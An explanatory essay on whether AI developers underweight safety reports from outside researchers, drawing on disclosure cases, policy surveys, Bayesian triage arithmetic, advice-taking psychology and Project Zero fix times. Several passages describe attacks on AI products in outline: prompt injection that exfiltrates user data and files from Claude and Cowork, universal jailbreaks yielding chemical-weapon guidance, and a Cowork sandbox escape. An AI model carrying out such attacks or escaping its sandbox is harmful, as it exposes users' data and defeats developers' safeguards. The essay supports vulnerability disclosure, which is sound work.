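# Do AI developers discount safety findings made by outsiders?

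## What it means to discount an outside safety finding

AI developers learn about flaws in their models partly from their own staff and partly from outsiders such as security researchers, rival companies and government testers. Whoever finds a flaw, the developer decides whether to reproduce and repair it, rate it as minor, or close the report. Some outside researchers complain that developers take their reports less seriously than the evidence warrants. This is hard to check because several innocent causes produce the same behaviour.

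On 25 October 2025, the security researcher Johann Rehberger told Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, that an attacker could use a feature of Claude to extract a user's private data. He filed the report through HackerOne, a platform on which companies receive such reports. According to *Claude Pirate*, his post about the flaw on the blog Embrace The Red, Anthropic closed the ticket an hour later as out of scope, calling the flaw a matter of model safety. Rehberger disagreed and published his finding. On 30 October he added an update saying that Anthropic had confirmed that flaws of this kind were in scope and that it had closed the ticket by mistake, which it attributed to a hiccup in its process.

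An hour is a short time, and the correction came only after publication. Disdain for outsiders could explain this, but a hurried reader who misapplied a list of exclusions would have behaved the same way. Nobody outside Anthropic knows how the company would have handled an employee's report of the same flaw.

Rehberger's report was an external finding, meaning evidence of a flaw or dangerous capability from someone who does not work for the developer. Source discounting means giving a finding less weight than its evidence deserves because of who produced it. Giving little weight to a report with weak evidence is therefore not source discounting. Neglecting a good report because the team is short-staffed is a mistake, but it isn't source discounting either.

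Management researchers call it not-invented-here bias when people discount knowledge from outside their own group or organisation. Hannen, Antons and colleagues, in *Containing the Not-Invented-Here Syndrome in external knowledge absorption and open innovation*, define it as an individual's negative attitude towards knowledge from another field, organisation or geography. People with this attitude tend to reject outside knowledge whatever its value, and researchers have looked for this tendency in laboratories and in firms. The definition covers only individual attitudes, but a company's rules can also lead it to discount outside knowledge, even if nobody there feels hostile towards it.

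Those rules make up the intake process, the steps from receipt of a report to a decision: channel, acknowledgement, triage, severity rating, fix and disclosure. Triage is the first sorting of reports into valid, invalid, duplicate, urgent or out of scope. CERT/CC is a centre that has relayed reports between researchers and software vendors since 1988. Its guide, *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, adapts an international standard on the same subject. In the guide, an analyst first validates a report by checking that it is accurate, then prioritises it against the other reports in hand. A developer may therefore accept that an outsider's finding is right and still give it the lowest priority.

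### Kinds of finding and kinds of outsider

A developer's room for judgement depends on what the outsider has found. A vulnerability, in the narrow sense, is an exploitable flaw in the software around a model, such as a faulty permission check. An engineer can usually follow the reported steps, see the flaw and patch it. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to do what its safeguards should block, and a universal jailbreak works across a wide range of harmful requests. Because models answer with some randomness, a jailbreak may work on one attempt and fail on the next. The remedy may be a new filter or further training. A dangerous-capability finding is evidence that a model can materially help with serious harm, such as a cyberattack or a biological weapon, even if nothing is broken. The evidence consists of test results that take expertise to interpret, and the remedy may be to restrict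 the model.

Developers draw the lines slightly differently. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* explains that the agreement the industry body's members signed in March 2025 treats jailbreaks as a type of vulnerability and "capabilities of concern" as a separate category. The narrower split is more useful here because many companies accept reports about their code through one channel and reports about model behaviour through another, or not at all.

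How a developer treats a finding also depends on who sends it. Independent researchers often have no contact inside the company and no track record that the person triaging reports would recognise. Rival companies have the expertise but also a commercial motive to make a competitor's product look unsafe, and Hannen and colleagues cite earlier work in which knowledge from competitors met particular resistance. Government institutes can bring official standing, along with the prospect of regulation. A rival's motive is a fair reason to check its claim carefully, but it is little reason to doubt the result once the developer's own engineers have reproduced it.

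### Where a finding can lose weight

A safety finding can be lost before anyone reads it if the company has no channel for receiving it. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors and found that 36% had no reporting channel. Only 8% of companies that provide models lacked one, so the gap lies mostly with smaller firms and makers of data-science tools. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) found that even among frontier developers, only OpenAI and Anthropic had any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Both authors work in AI safety research and have reported flaws to developers, so they have first-hand knowledge but also a side in the dispute.

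A company may also leave a report unanswered. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed evidence of a universal jailbreak, including redacted proof of guidance on a chemical weapon, to the safety address of SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, and received only an automated reply. Silence is poor evidence of what a company did, since it may fix a flaw without telling anyone, but it leaves the sender unable to supply missing details or correct a misunderstanding. Many policies do not commit to a response time. Piao and colleagues found such a commitment in 31% of the policies that do not mention AI and 65% of those that do.

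Then there is exclusion by scope. A finding is out of scope when the recipient's published rules exclude it, whatever the quality of the report. Eleven of the policies that Piao and colleagues read mention jailbreaks, and three of those accept them. The vendors' reasons for excluding AI findings of various kinds are worth listing, because few are frivolous:

- Eight vendors cited a lack of demonstrable impact.
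- Seven described the behaviour as expected of the model.
- Five pointed to problems that nobody can reproduce consistently.
- Four accepted the risk as low.
- Two argued that they could not patch the problem directly.

A developer that excludes a finding from one programme may still consider it through another. In a version of its bounty policy on HackerOne, Anthropic pays outsiders for valid reports only on infrastructure and code, and asks people with jailbreaks to write to a separate address. The finding gets less weight if this second route has fewer staff, no reward or no deadline. Only outsiders face this disadvantage, because an employee who finds the same jailbreak can take it directly to the team responsible, whatever the bounty's scope.

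When a finding reaches a developer, the developer may lower its severity rating, which is a judgement of how much harm the flaw could cause. Developers grade jailbreaks themselves, often using unpublished rubrics, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that companies that advertise their models' robustness have a motive to grade low. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for several developers before release. He and Barton-Cooper write that companies listen even to FAR.AI only to a point, disputing the severity of its findings and giving no guarantee that they will act. The motive is plausible, but their article does not show how often it changes a rating. Measuring that would require the rubrics and the developers' internal grades.

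The last sign of discounting is a slow or missing fix. In January 2026, two days after Anthropic released a preview of Claude Cowork, the security firm PromptArmor showed that an attacker could steal files from it through a weakness already known from Rehberger's work. The Decoder's *Claude Cowork hit with file-stealing prompt injection days after Anthropic's launch* relayed the firm's allegation that Anthropic had acknowledged the earlier problem and never fixed it. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* later credited an outside disclosure with exposing the weakness in Cowork and described a fix. If PromptArmor was right, Anthropic had acknowledged the problem in October and still not fixed it by January. Such a delay is better evidence of how much weight a developer gave a finding than anything in the correspondence, though it doesn't show why the developer delayed.

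### Other causes of the same behaviour

The most obvious alternative explanation is the number of invalid reports. Bounty programmes attract a great many of them, and a reviewer who has just read forty will skim the next report, even if it is valid. The reviewer is, in a sense, judging the source, but that judgement is based on experience. The arithmetic below shows how far it can go before it becomes a bias.

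Outside reports may also do worse because they often lack detail, since outsiders cannot see a system's logs or code. A developer that cannot reproduce a problem has little to act on, and Anthropic's policy calls for enough detail to replicate the issue. An employee's first note may have just as little detail, but a colleague can easily ask for more. If missing detail is the whole explanation, outside reports that include a complete, working demonstration should do as well as internal ones.

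HackerOne's *Your TL;DR Summary of The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* points out that vendors have to rank each report against the others already in progress and against new feature development. If a lack of staff were the only reason outside findings waited, internal findings would wait too, and hiring would shorten the wait for both.

Fear of liability or bad publicity differs from other reasons for discounting a finding because it can lead a company to neglect one it fully believes. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote a warning from legal scholars that a record of known risks "might later help plaintiffs establish negligence". A company with this fear would say least about the most serious and best-documented reports, and might well fix the flaw in private, whereas a company that simply distrusts outsiders would ignore weak and strong reports alike and leave the flaw in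 place. An outsider who gets no response can't tell from the silence which reason applies.

Some rejections reflect real disagreement about severity. In March 2026 the security company Armadin reported a way around the protections in Claude Cowork. Anthropic declined the report four days later because the attacker would already need to be running code on the victim's machine. SiliconANGLE's *Armadin details full sandbox escape in Claude Cowork but Anthropic disputes risk* (2026) describes both positions. Even if Anthropic was wrong, the disagreement was about what the protections are for, and it would have been the same if an employee had raised the issue.

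Disagreement of this sort is common even where resentment of outsiders plays no part. Software security has a standard scale, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which combines eight judgements about a flaw into a score from 0 to 10. *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities* (Zhang, Massacci and Zhang, 2026) compared the scores in the main US database with those from 266 organisations that register flaws. For 73% of the organisations, the median entry differed from the database on at least one of the eight judgements. Some organisations gave different scores to flaws that they had described in identical words. Individuals are also inconsistent. In a follow-up survey for *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2023), 59 users of the scale rated flaws from an earlier survey again, and 68% of them gave different severity ratings the second time.

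A developer that rates a jailbreak as low severity isn't necessarily being defensive. CERT/CC, which has no model of its own to protect, described a set of jailbreaks affecting ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and other chatbots as "of low severity on their own", though it warned that a motivated attacker could do real harm with them. Several of the vendors changed their services despite the low rating.

### How much doubt the source can justify

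Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, separates reasonable doubt about a sender from bias. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 60% of the reports from a developer's own staff are valid, compared with 5% of those from outsiders. A triager gives every report a first reading, which valid reports pass ten times as often as invalid ones (80% versus 8%).

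Suppose that 50 of 1,000 outside reports are valid, and that a triager passes 40 of the valid reports and 76 of the invalid ones. About 34% of the outside reports that pass (40 of 116) are then valid. If 480 valid and 32 invalid reports pass out of 1,000 internal ones, about 94% of those that pass are valid. The triager should therefore have far more confidence in an internal report that passes than in an outside one, even after applying the same test to both with equal rigour.

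The odds that a report is valid equal the odds before the evidence multiplied by the strength of the evidence. Internal reports start at odds of 60 to 40, or 1.5, and outside reports at 5 to 95, or about 0.053. If an engineer then reproduces the flaw, so that all the evidence together favours validity by 200 to 1, the odds become 300 to 1 for the internal report and about 10.5 to 1 for the outside one.

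| Stage (invented numbers) | Evidence for validity | Internal report | Outside report | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On arrival | none yet | 60% | 5% | 55 points |
| After a first reading | 10 to 1 | 94% | 34% | 59 points |
| After reproduction | 200 to 1 in total | 99.7% | 91% | about 8 points |

The first reading widens the gap slightly. Reproduction then closes most of it, and at 2,000 to 1 the outside report would have a 99% chance of being valid. So a developer may reasonably doubt an outsider's report at first, and even make it wait, but this doubt should mostly disappear once its own engineers have seen the flaw. If the company still gives a reproduced outside finding only even odds of being valid, the invalid reports it receives can't explain why, and a gap that large suggests bias.

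After a first reading, a developer may correctly estimate a 34% chance that a finding is real. If nobody tries to reproduce the finding, that estimate can stay the same indefinitely. Whether the developer should stop there depends on the stakes. It can put off checking a trivial display error, but not a one-in-three chance of a working route to weapon instructions.

The 5% is also the rate for all outside reports taken together. If 60% of a particular testing group's past reports held up, its next one should start at 60% and reach 94% after a first reading, as an employee's would. Starting it at 5% because it came from outside is source discounting. The calculation covers only whether a report is valid. Once a flaw is confirmed, who reported it has almost no bearing on how much damage it could do, so the general error rate of outsiders doesn't justify a low severity rating.

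### What a fair test would need

The direct way to detect source discounting is a matched comparison of findings that are equal in quality and differ only in who reported them. The findings would have to concern the same product and the same kind of flaw, be equally detailed and about as hard to fix, and arrive when staff were about equally busy. Someone who did not know the source would have to judge their severity. Researchers could then compare the time to a first human reply, the developer's rating, whether a fix followed, and how long the fix took.

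A developer could run a good version of this experiment cheaply. It would take a batch of real reports, randomly assign each an internal or external sender, and have triagers who had not seen the reports before rate them. Raters disagree so much with one another and with their own earlier ratings that the batch would need to be large to distinguish a consistent bias against outsiders from this random variation.

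Past records are a weaker substitute. Employees fix many small problems without recording them, so the internal findings on file may be the serious ones. If so, a company that fixed those faster would only be setting sensible priorities. Outsiders find flaws that internal tests missed, and these may be more unusual and take longer to fix.

Even these records are mostly unavailable. Piao and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot cover vendors' internal testing or private bounty programmes. Anthropic's account of how it contains Claude describes outside disclosures alongside a discovery by its own testers, but does not give the time from report to fix for either. A researcher who has waited ninety days for a patch usually cannot find out how long the vendor took to fix a problem that an employee reported the same week.

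## Experiments on how people and firms weigh outside knowledge

Developers rarely publish records that would show whether they discount findings because of their source, so the closest evidence comes from corporate laboratories, psychology experiments, and organisations that ask the public for ideas. The results are mixed. Several of the best-known studies also don't compare insiders with outsiders, which limits how much they reveal about a developer's treatment of an outside report.

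### Research teams that lost touch with their field

Before anyone had measured it, engineers suspected that a team whose members had worked together for years came to believe it had a monopoly on knowledge in its area. They called this the "not invented here" syndrome. Katz and Allen (1980), in *An Empirical Test of the Not Invented Here (NIH) Syndrome*, looked for it in the research laboratory of a large American corporation and obtained complete data on 50 project groups. The laboratory's professionals listed everyone they had talked to about work on one randomly chosen day a week for 15 weeks. Nine senior managers rated the groups whose work they knew on a scale from 1 to 7.

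Groups whose members had averaged less than a year and a half together scored 4.29. Those between a year and a half and five years scored between 4.8 and 4.9, and those at five years or more scored 4.07. Among the 30 groups with at least two and a half years together, those together longer also talked less with professionals outside the company. The correlation was −0.32, so time together accounted for about a tenth of the variation in outside contact.

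This study is weaker evidence for the bias than its reputation as the classic evidence suggests. People still cite it, usually in its journal version, *Investigating the Not Invented Here (NIH) syndrome* (1982). Katz and Allen expected inward-looking teams to talk more among themselves, but the long-serving teams talked less. Contact with suppliers and customers did not fall.

The loss of outside contact did not explain much of the fall in performance either. In the 12 groups doing development work, the correlation between time together and performance was −0.39, and −0.42 after Katz and Allen controlled for contact with outside professionals. In the 12 groups doing technical service, the same adjustment changed it from −0.44 to −0.36. Conversations with the company's own marketing and manufacturing staff mattered more for the development groups, and conversations within the team mattered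 more for the service groups.

Katz and Allen suggest that people who stay in one job settle into routines, grow attached to their past decisions and come to rely on their own experience. That is plausible, but they did not measure how any team judged an outside idea. A team that stops talking to university researchers may never hear of a good idea, rather than hear it and dismiss it. A developer that receives a security researcher's report has at least had the chance to learn of the finding.

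Later work studied the attitude itself rather than communication. Antons and Piller (2015), in *Opening the black box of "not invented here"*, distinguished attitudes from the biases in decisions and the behaviour that may follow from them. In 2017, thirty-five years after the journal article, researchers published instruments for measuring the attitude, including an implicit-association test, which infers an attitude from how quickly people sort words or images into pairs. They suggested using the instruments to test whether people with the attitude actually reject good outside knowledge, as earlier writers had postulated.

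### How far people move towards advice

Psychologists have much more data on a simpler situation. In a judge-advisor experiment, a participant (the judge) estimates some quantity, such as the distance between two cities, then sees another person's estimate and may revise the first one. The experimenter calculates how far the judge moved:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

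Suppose an engineer thinks a jailbreak works on 10% of attempts. An outside researcher puts the figure at 50%, and the engineer revises the estimate to 22%. The engineer's weight on the researcher's estimate is (22 − 10) / (50 − 10) = 0.3. A weight of 0 means the engineer ignored the researcher's figure, and 1 means the engineer adopted it.

Researchers usually treat 0.5 as the rational weight to give an advisor's estimate, because averaging two people's estimates partly cancels their errors. This assumes the two are about equally accurate. If their errors are independent and neither tends to guess too high or too low, the best weight is the judge's error variance divided by the sum of both variances. That is 0.5 when they are equally accurate, but 1 / (1 + 4) = 0.2 when the advisor's typical error is twice the judge's. A weight below 0.5 is therefore a mistake only if the advisor's accuracy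 justified a higher one.

Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, pooled 129 independent datasets covering 17,296 people. On average, people moved their estimates 39% of the way towards the advice. The experimenter's description of the advisor had the strongest influence on how far they moved. They moved 48% of the way when the description suggested good advice, 37% when it was neutral and 32% when it suggested poor advice. The table applies these weights to the invented jailbreak example. Its last column assumes that the engineer and the researcher are in fact equally accurate, and sets the expected squared error of the engineer's first estimate at 1.

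| How the judge treats the advice | Weight | Engineer's revised estimate | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 0 | 10% | 1.00 |
| Believes the advisor is poor | 0.32 | 22.8% | 0.56 |
| Knows nothing about the advisor | 0.37 | 24.8% | 0.53 |
| Believes the advisor is good | 0.48 | 29.2% | 0.50 |
| Averages the two | 0.50 | 30% | 0.50 |

A person who moderately underweights advice, moving 37% of the way from their own estimate toward the advice, still gets most of its benefit, and only someone who ignores it loses the whole benefit.

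An average weight of 0.39 could come from a population in which everyone moves 39% of the way toward the advice, or from one in which many people don't move at all. The second is much worse when a company has to decide whether to act on a report. *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, by Helmer, Ventura and colleagues, reanalysed more than 100,000 judgements from 49 studies in a newer meta-analysis, separating cases where people declined the advice, adopted it or settled somewhere between. Compromise was the most common response overall and full adoption was fairly rare, but studies varied a great deal, and in some of them people declined advice more often than they compromised.

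The 39% may be too high. Bailey and colleagues found signs that studies with low weights had gone unpublished. Experimenters also usually record a weight of zero when a judge moves away from the advice, which raises the average.

Judges may discount advice because they know the reasons behind their own estimate but can't see the advisor's. They may also give more weight to the harm from an unknown advisor's bad advice than to the benefit from good advice, which would explain why they treated unknown advisors almost as warily as those described as poor. Some discounting may also be a sensible default, since advice may be deceptive, careless or misunderstood. Simulated populations of advice-takers evolve towards discounting under any of those conditions.

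All three would apply to a developer reading a stranger's report and, somewhat less strongly, to an engineer reading a colleague's note. In the typical experiment the judge and the advisor are anonymous, and in 111 of the 129 data sets they communicated only through a computer. The experiments therefore show that people favour their own judgement over another person's, but not that they favour a colleague's judgement over an outsider's, which is what source discounting by a developer would require.

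Telling judges that the advisor was good rather than poor raised the weight they gave the advice by 16 percentage points. This is the closest parallel to the difference between employees and outsiders, since an employee's job title serves as an introduction and an unknown researcher writing to a company has none.

### Power and confidence

Whoever triages a report has power over what happens to it, and power appears to make people less receptive to advice. In *The detrimental effects of power on confidence, advice taking, and accuracy*, See and colleagues (2011) surveyed 208 people about to start a business degree, most of them still in full-time work. Participants rated their own power at work, and their co-workers (four per participant, on average) rated how open the participants were to others' opinions. Those with more power took less advice, but the link was slight. An increase of one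 standard deviation in power was associated with a decrease of 0.12 standard deviations in advice taking.

The link was stronger, at −0.32, in a laboratory task where 63 undergraduates estimated the tuition fees of seven American universities and then saw answers supposedly given by a fellow student. The answers were actually the true fees, rounded to the nearest hundred dollars. On average, participants moved 45% of the way towards them, and those who felt more powerful moved less.

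See and colleagues attribute the effect to confidence. People with more power were surer of their first answers, and once the researchers controlled for that confidence, the link between power and advice taking was no longer statistically significant. In two further experiments, the researchers manipulated participants' sense of power and found the same pattern. In the second, participants made to feel powerful also ended up less accurate.

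*Power, competitiveness, and advice taking* (Tost, Gino and Larrick, 2012) reported that people made to feel powerful discounted advice from experts as heavily as advice from novices, apparently because they felt they were competing with the experts. When the researchers encouraged these participants to feel cooperative, the participants gave experts more weight again. This would matter for specialists who report dangerous capabilities, but the result needs independent replication before anyone relies on it. Francesca Gino is the subject of Many Co-Authors, a project that asked all 143 of her collaborators where the data in their joint papers came from and publishes their answers without vetting them.

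Confidence could plausibly lead people at an AI company to discount outside findings. Engineers who have spent months testing a safeguard have good reason to be confident in it. If an outsider then reports that it fails, they will be more inclined to doubt the report, even if they have no opinion of outsiders.

### Managers who prefer outsiders' ideas

Other research has found the opposite of not-invented-here bias. In *Valuing Internal vs. External Knowledge*, Menon and Pfeffer (2003) studied two American companies where managers seemed to value an idea more when it came from outside the company.

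Managers at Fresh Choice, a chain of salad restaurants, admired the service at Zoopa, a smaller competitor, and copied its training materials, parts of its menu and its restaurant design. In 1997 Fresh Choice bought Zoopa, partly to acquire its know-how. Fresh Choice's managers then lost interest in what Zoopa's people knew and concentrated on cutting their costs. All three Zoopa general managers who had joined with the purchase left within three months.

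In the mid-1990s, Xerox's own researchers built Documents.com, a service for printing, summarising and translating documents over the internet. Executives found fault with it and had stopped funding it by 1999. But when an outside firm, Impresse, appeared with a similar product about three years after the Xerox project began, Xerox sent two managers to look into a partnership or a purchase.

Both cases have other explanations. Xerox's executives may have been responding to proof of demand, since Impresse had attracted investors and attention by then. The chief scientist of the research centre that built Documents.com acknowledged that the idea had not been clearly right three years earlier. Fresh Choice discovered after the purchase that Zoopa had high food costs and wasted a lot of food, so its lower opinion of Zoopa may have been correct.

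Menon and Pfeffer added two surveys. In one, 42 mid-career managers rated how important various kinds of learning were to their organisation's success. Learning from outside scored 4.3 out of 5, and learning from colleagues elsewhere in the organisation scored 3.9. The outside score included learning from customers, though, which managers could rate highly without preferring outsiders in general.

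In the other, more informative survey, Menon and Pfeffer asked 110 business students to award bonuses of up to $100 to two hotel managers with similar results. One had copied a service from another hotel in the same chain, and the other had copied one from the chain's chief competitor. The students gave the manager who copied the competitor an average of $57.10, against $42.31 for the manager who copied a colleague. They also rated the first manager as more creative and more competent. If real bosses reward people in this way, looking outside the company for ideas helps employees' careers.

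Menon and Pfeffer propose two mechanisms. The first is status. Colleagues compete for promotion and pay, so using a colleague's idea helps a competitor, while using an outside firm's idea looks like initiative. The second is scarcity. Managers can inspect an internal project closely enough to see all its faults, but they see an outside product only when it is finished, and the effort of learning about it makes it seem more valuable.

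Menon, Thompson and Choi (2006), in *Tainted Knowledge vs. Tempting Knowledge*, tested the first mechanism in three studies. The more threatening people found a rival inside their organisation, the more they avoided that rival's knowledge, whereas greater threat from an outside rival made them pursue the knowledge more. People expected to lose more status by using an internal rival's idea, and they valued the idea less as a result. The pattern weakened after self-affirmation, an exercise that bolsters people's sense of their own worth. This is good evidence for the status explanation, because boosting self-worth should make little difference if people were judging the ideas on their merits.

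In *Tainted Knowledge vs. Tempting Knowledge*, a Chicago Booth Review article about the research, Menon argues that both the originator of an idea and the co-worker who was willing to learn from a peer deserve credit. The article attributes the bias to incentives that neglect employees who learn from their peers, and warns that a company may pay consultants for knowledge it already has.

These findings can be reconciled with the research on not-invented-here bias if people resist knowledge when they would lose something by accepting it. An outsider's idea may threaten the settled habits of a stable team with little internal competition, while managers competing for promotion may feel more threatened by a colleague's idea. If so, we can't assume that AI developers share a general preference for insiders or outsiders, because an employee's response to a finding would depend on what they stand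 to lose by accepting it.

### When too many suggestions arrive

Teams that receive reports from the public usually have many waiting for review, a situation that none of the work so far deals with. In *Distant search, narrow attention*, Piezunka and Dahlander (2015) studied how 922 organisations, ranging from city governments to companies in 14 industries, handled 105,127 suggestions from outside contributors.

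Piezunka and Dahlander measured the content, structural and personal distance between each suggestion and the organisation. Each kind of distance independently made the organisation less likely to pay attention to the suggestion, and all three effects grew stronger as the number of suggestions rose. Organisations that had asked outsiders for unfamiliar ideas ended up paying attention to familiar ones.

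Organisations can do this without being hostile to outsiders. In INSEAD Knowledge's *Crowdsourcing Is Not a Numbers Game*, Piezunka compares them to someone who returns from a week's holiday to a crowded inbox and answers the easiest messages first. Some organisations also expect staff to act on a fixed share of suggestions, and staff can meet that quota fastest by choosing ideas that need little work. He recommends seeking a hundred ideas from a very diverse group rather than ten thousand from anyone.

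In a follow-up, Park, Piezunka and Dahlander (2024) found that contributors study which ideas an organisation has selected and adjust their own to match, while those whose ideas do not fit tend to stop submitting. According to ScienMag's *Businesses unintentionally discourage diverse ideas* (2024), the analysis covered 1.44 million ideas, and organisations that chose more consistently tended to favour similar ideas.

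Every contributor in this research was an outsider, so it can't show whether the organisations would have treated employees' suggestions better. It does show that they treated some outsiders better than others. A report in a familiar format about a familiar kind of flaw, from someone the company already knows, will probably get more attention than an equally good report from a stranger about something new, and the gap will probably widen as the number of reports grows. Researchers whose unusual findings get little attention may stop sending them, and the company, seeing fewer such reports, may conclude that there is little to find.

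### From useful ideas to bad news

The effect of crowding is probably the result that transfers best to AI developers. It comes from real organisations that sort outside submissions with limited staff, and it only requires the staff to be busy. The main difference is that safety reports are more urgent. Nobody is harmed if a city government overlooks a good suggestion, but an AI developer's triage team that knows the stakes may search harder for the rare serious report.

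The advice experiments partly apply to AI developers. A severity rating is an estimate, and people probably make one much as they estimate distances. But a company must eventually decide whether to act, and if it acts only above some threshold, a small discount can lead it to ignore a finding entirely. Suppose the developer in the earlier example investigates any jailbreak that it believes works at least 25% of the time. Given the same evidence, an engineer who thinks well of the researcher revises the estimate to 29.2% and investigates, while one who knows nothing about the researcher revises it to 24.8% and closes the report.

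However, participants in these experiments usually could not check the advice they received. An engineer can run a reported jailbreak a hundred times and count how often it works, so the discounting that psychologists measure should matter mostly before anyone tries to reproduce the finding. Findings about dangerous capabilities are more vulnerable to discounting because checking one can take weeks of expert work.

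The preference for outsiders' knowledge is the hardest result to apply to AI developers. The hotel manager who copied a competitor gained a new service and got credit for finding it, whereas an engineer who accepts a report of a flaw gets extra work, perhaps a delayed release, and the knowledge that a safeguard failed. These drawbacks arise whether the report comes from a colleague or a stranger, so reluctance to hear bad news would not by itself put outsiders at a disadvantage. An outsider may publish the flaw, which would embarrass the company but also give it a reason to act quickly.

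Managers find another firm's product more attractive when missing detail hides its faults, but missing detail in a vulnerability report counts against the finding.

None of these studies tested how people respond to bad news about their own work when the only difference is whether it comes from inside or outside. Field experiments with security warnings come closer, because researchers change the sender and keep the flaw the same.

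## How fast vendors fix flaws found by insiders and outsiders

Software companies have dealt with outside reports of security flaws for decades, and for some companies the dates of reports and fixes are public. If vendors discount outsiders' findings, flaws that outsiders report should take longer to fix than equally serious ones that employees report. The most useful figures come from Project Zero, a Google team that looks for security flaws in Google's and its competitors' products. They give little support to the idea that Google favours findings from its own staff. They are much weaker evidence of how vendors treat unknown outsiders.

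### The same researchers reporting to Google and its competitors

When Project Zero finds a flaw, it sends the vendor a technical description and gives the vendor 90 days to release a fix (Project Zero, 2019). The team publishes the details 30 days after the fix comes out, or at the deadline if there is no fix. It may give a vendor another 14 days if the vendor commits to finishing in that time. The team reports flaws in Google's own software through the channel Google offers to outside researchers, and follows the same steps they do (Project Zero, 2019).

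Google, Apple and Microsoft receive reports from the same people, in the same form and under the same deadline, but only Google employs them. If vendors take colleagues' findings more seriously than outsiders', Google should respond faster than the other two.

This comes close to a matched comparison, but it compares how different companies handle reports from the same team. A fair test would compare different reporters at the same company, because companies differ in many ways that affect how fast they fix flaws. The team also uses the public channel, so it gives up an ordinary employee's main advantage, direct access to the engineers responsible. The comparison can therefore only detect whether Google's reviewers give extra weight to a colleague's report after it arrives.

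### Response times from 2019 to 2021

Between January 2019 and December 2021, Project Zero reported 376 flaws under its 90-day deadline. Schoen, a member of the team, found that vendors had fixed 351 of them (93.4%) and refused to fix 14 (3.7%), and that 11 remained open. Google took an average of 44 days to release a fix, Apple 69 and Microsoft 83.

Those three averages fit the theory that Google treats its own people's findings better, but the rest of the figures fit it badly. The developers of Linux, who have no such tie to Project Zero, averaged 25 days, and Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, averaged 46. Another 39 vendors and projects, most of which received reports of only one or two flaws, averaged 44 days, the same as Google. Google's own average was 49 days in 2019, 22 in 2020 and 53 in 2021, when the average for all vendors was 52.

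Much of the difference in fix times between the large companies comes from how often they release software. Microsoft ships most security fixes once a month. Apple bundles fixes for its browser and messaging apps into updates of the whole operating system, whereas Chrome has frequent releases of its own. Because browser code is open, anyone can see when a patch is added, so Schoen could split the fix time for three browsers into the days before the patch became public and the days from then until users received it.

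| Browser | Flaws | Report to public patch | Public patch to release | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome (Google) | 40 | 5.3 days | 24.6 days | 29.9 days |
| Firefox (Mozilla) | 8 | 16.6 days | 21.1 days | 37.8 days |
| WebKit (Apple) | 27 | 11.6 days | 61.1 days | 72.7 days |

Apple took about 43 days longer than Google in total, but more than 36 of those extra days came after Apple's engineers had written and published the patch, and so had accepted the finding. Only the gap of about six days in the first stage, before the patch was published, could reflect doubts about the report. Firefox looks slow at this stage partly because Mozilla holds patches back to give attackers less time to study them.

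Google's engineers still patched Chrome about twice as fast as Apple's patched WebKit. But Google's engineers seem to be quick with everyone's reports. In *On the Benefits of Bug Bounty Programs*, Sivagnanam, Atefi and colleagues (2021) examined the records of Chromium, the open-source project Chrome is built on, and found that half of all security flaws had a fix within eight days, counting those from employees, outsiders and automated tools together.

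Comparing phones is fairer than comparing whole companies, because every phone maker has to test and distribute operating system updates. Apple took an average of 70 days to fix flaws in iOS, and Samsung and Google each took an average of 72 days to fix flaws in their versions of Android. Without Chrome, Google's advantage disappears. But Google's figure, for Pixel phones, is based on only six flaws, and Schoen warns that with samples this small, the differences between vendors may not be statistically significant.

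The averages also leave out unfixed flaws. They cover 84 of the 85 flaws Project Zero reported to Apple and 56 of the 60 it reported to Google, but only 80 of the 96 it reported to Microsoft. A vendor that refuses difficult or doubtful reports can have a better average than one that accepts them and fixes the flaws slowly. Refusals may matter more than delays in judging whether vendors discount findings because they come from outsiders.

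### Slow fixes for Google's own phones

In July 2025 Project Zero began a trial in which it announces each report within a week of sending it, without technical details. Willis (2025) said this would help the public follow a fix from the first report to a user's device. The team's lists of flaws reported in 2025 and 2026 give the time each vendor took. The table compares these times with the earlier averages, using the 2025 list as it stood on 17 March 2026 and the 2026 list as it stood on 3 November.

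| Recipient | Average, 2019–2021 | Range for flaws reported in 2025 | Range for flaws reported in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Chrome and its V8 engine | 30 days | none listed | 12–58 days (3 flaws) |
| Google, Pixel phones | 72 days | 73–201 days (6 flaws) | 85–95 days (2 flaws), 4 overdue |
| Samsung, phones | 72 days | 1–67 days (9 flaws) | 36–77 days (8 flaws), 1 overdue |
| Apple | 69 days | none listed | 20–73 days (11 flaws) |
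| Microsoft | 83 days | 75–103 days (12 flaws) | 8–19 days (2 flaws) |
| Adobe | 65 days | 12–66 days (7 flaws) | 26–83 days (9 flaws) |
| Linux kernel | 25 days | none listed | 7–31 days (5 flaws) |

Release dates explain some of the spread in fix times. Microsoft fixed seven Windows flaws on 28 October 2025. It had received reports of two of them on 17 July and of the last on 14 August, so the fix times ranged from 75 to 103 days. On 17 November, Adobe released fixes for four flaws it had known about for 12 to 61 days. A difference of a few weeks between two fix times may therefore show only which flaw was reported sooner after the last update.

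Release dates can't explain the slowest fixes, which were Google's. In June 2025 Project Zero reported three flaws in BigWave, the driver that lets the Pixel 9's operating system control its video hardware. Google fixed all three on 5 January 2026, about 200 days later. On the 2026 list, six flaws had passed their deadline without a fix by 3 November. Five of them were in Google's products, and two of those five had been open for 231 days.

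The delay in fixing the BigWave flaws began with a low severity rating. Google first rated one of them Moderate, according to Project Zero's (2026) account of an attack that used it. Google's published criteria would have made it High, but they allow a lower rating if an attacker must already have privileged access. Project Zero argued that Google often applies this exception to flaws that attackers can reach with much less access. Google raised the rating to High on 18 September, one day before Project Zero published the flaw, and users did not get the fix until January.

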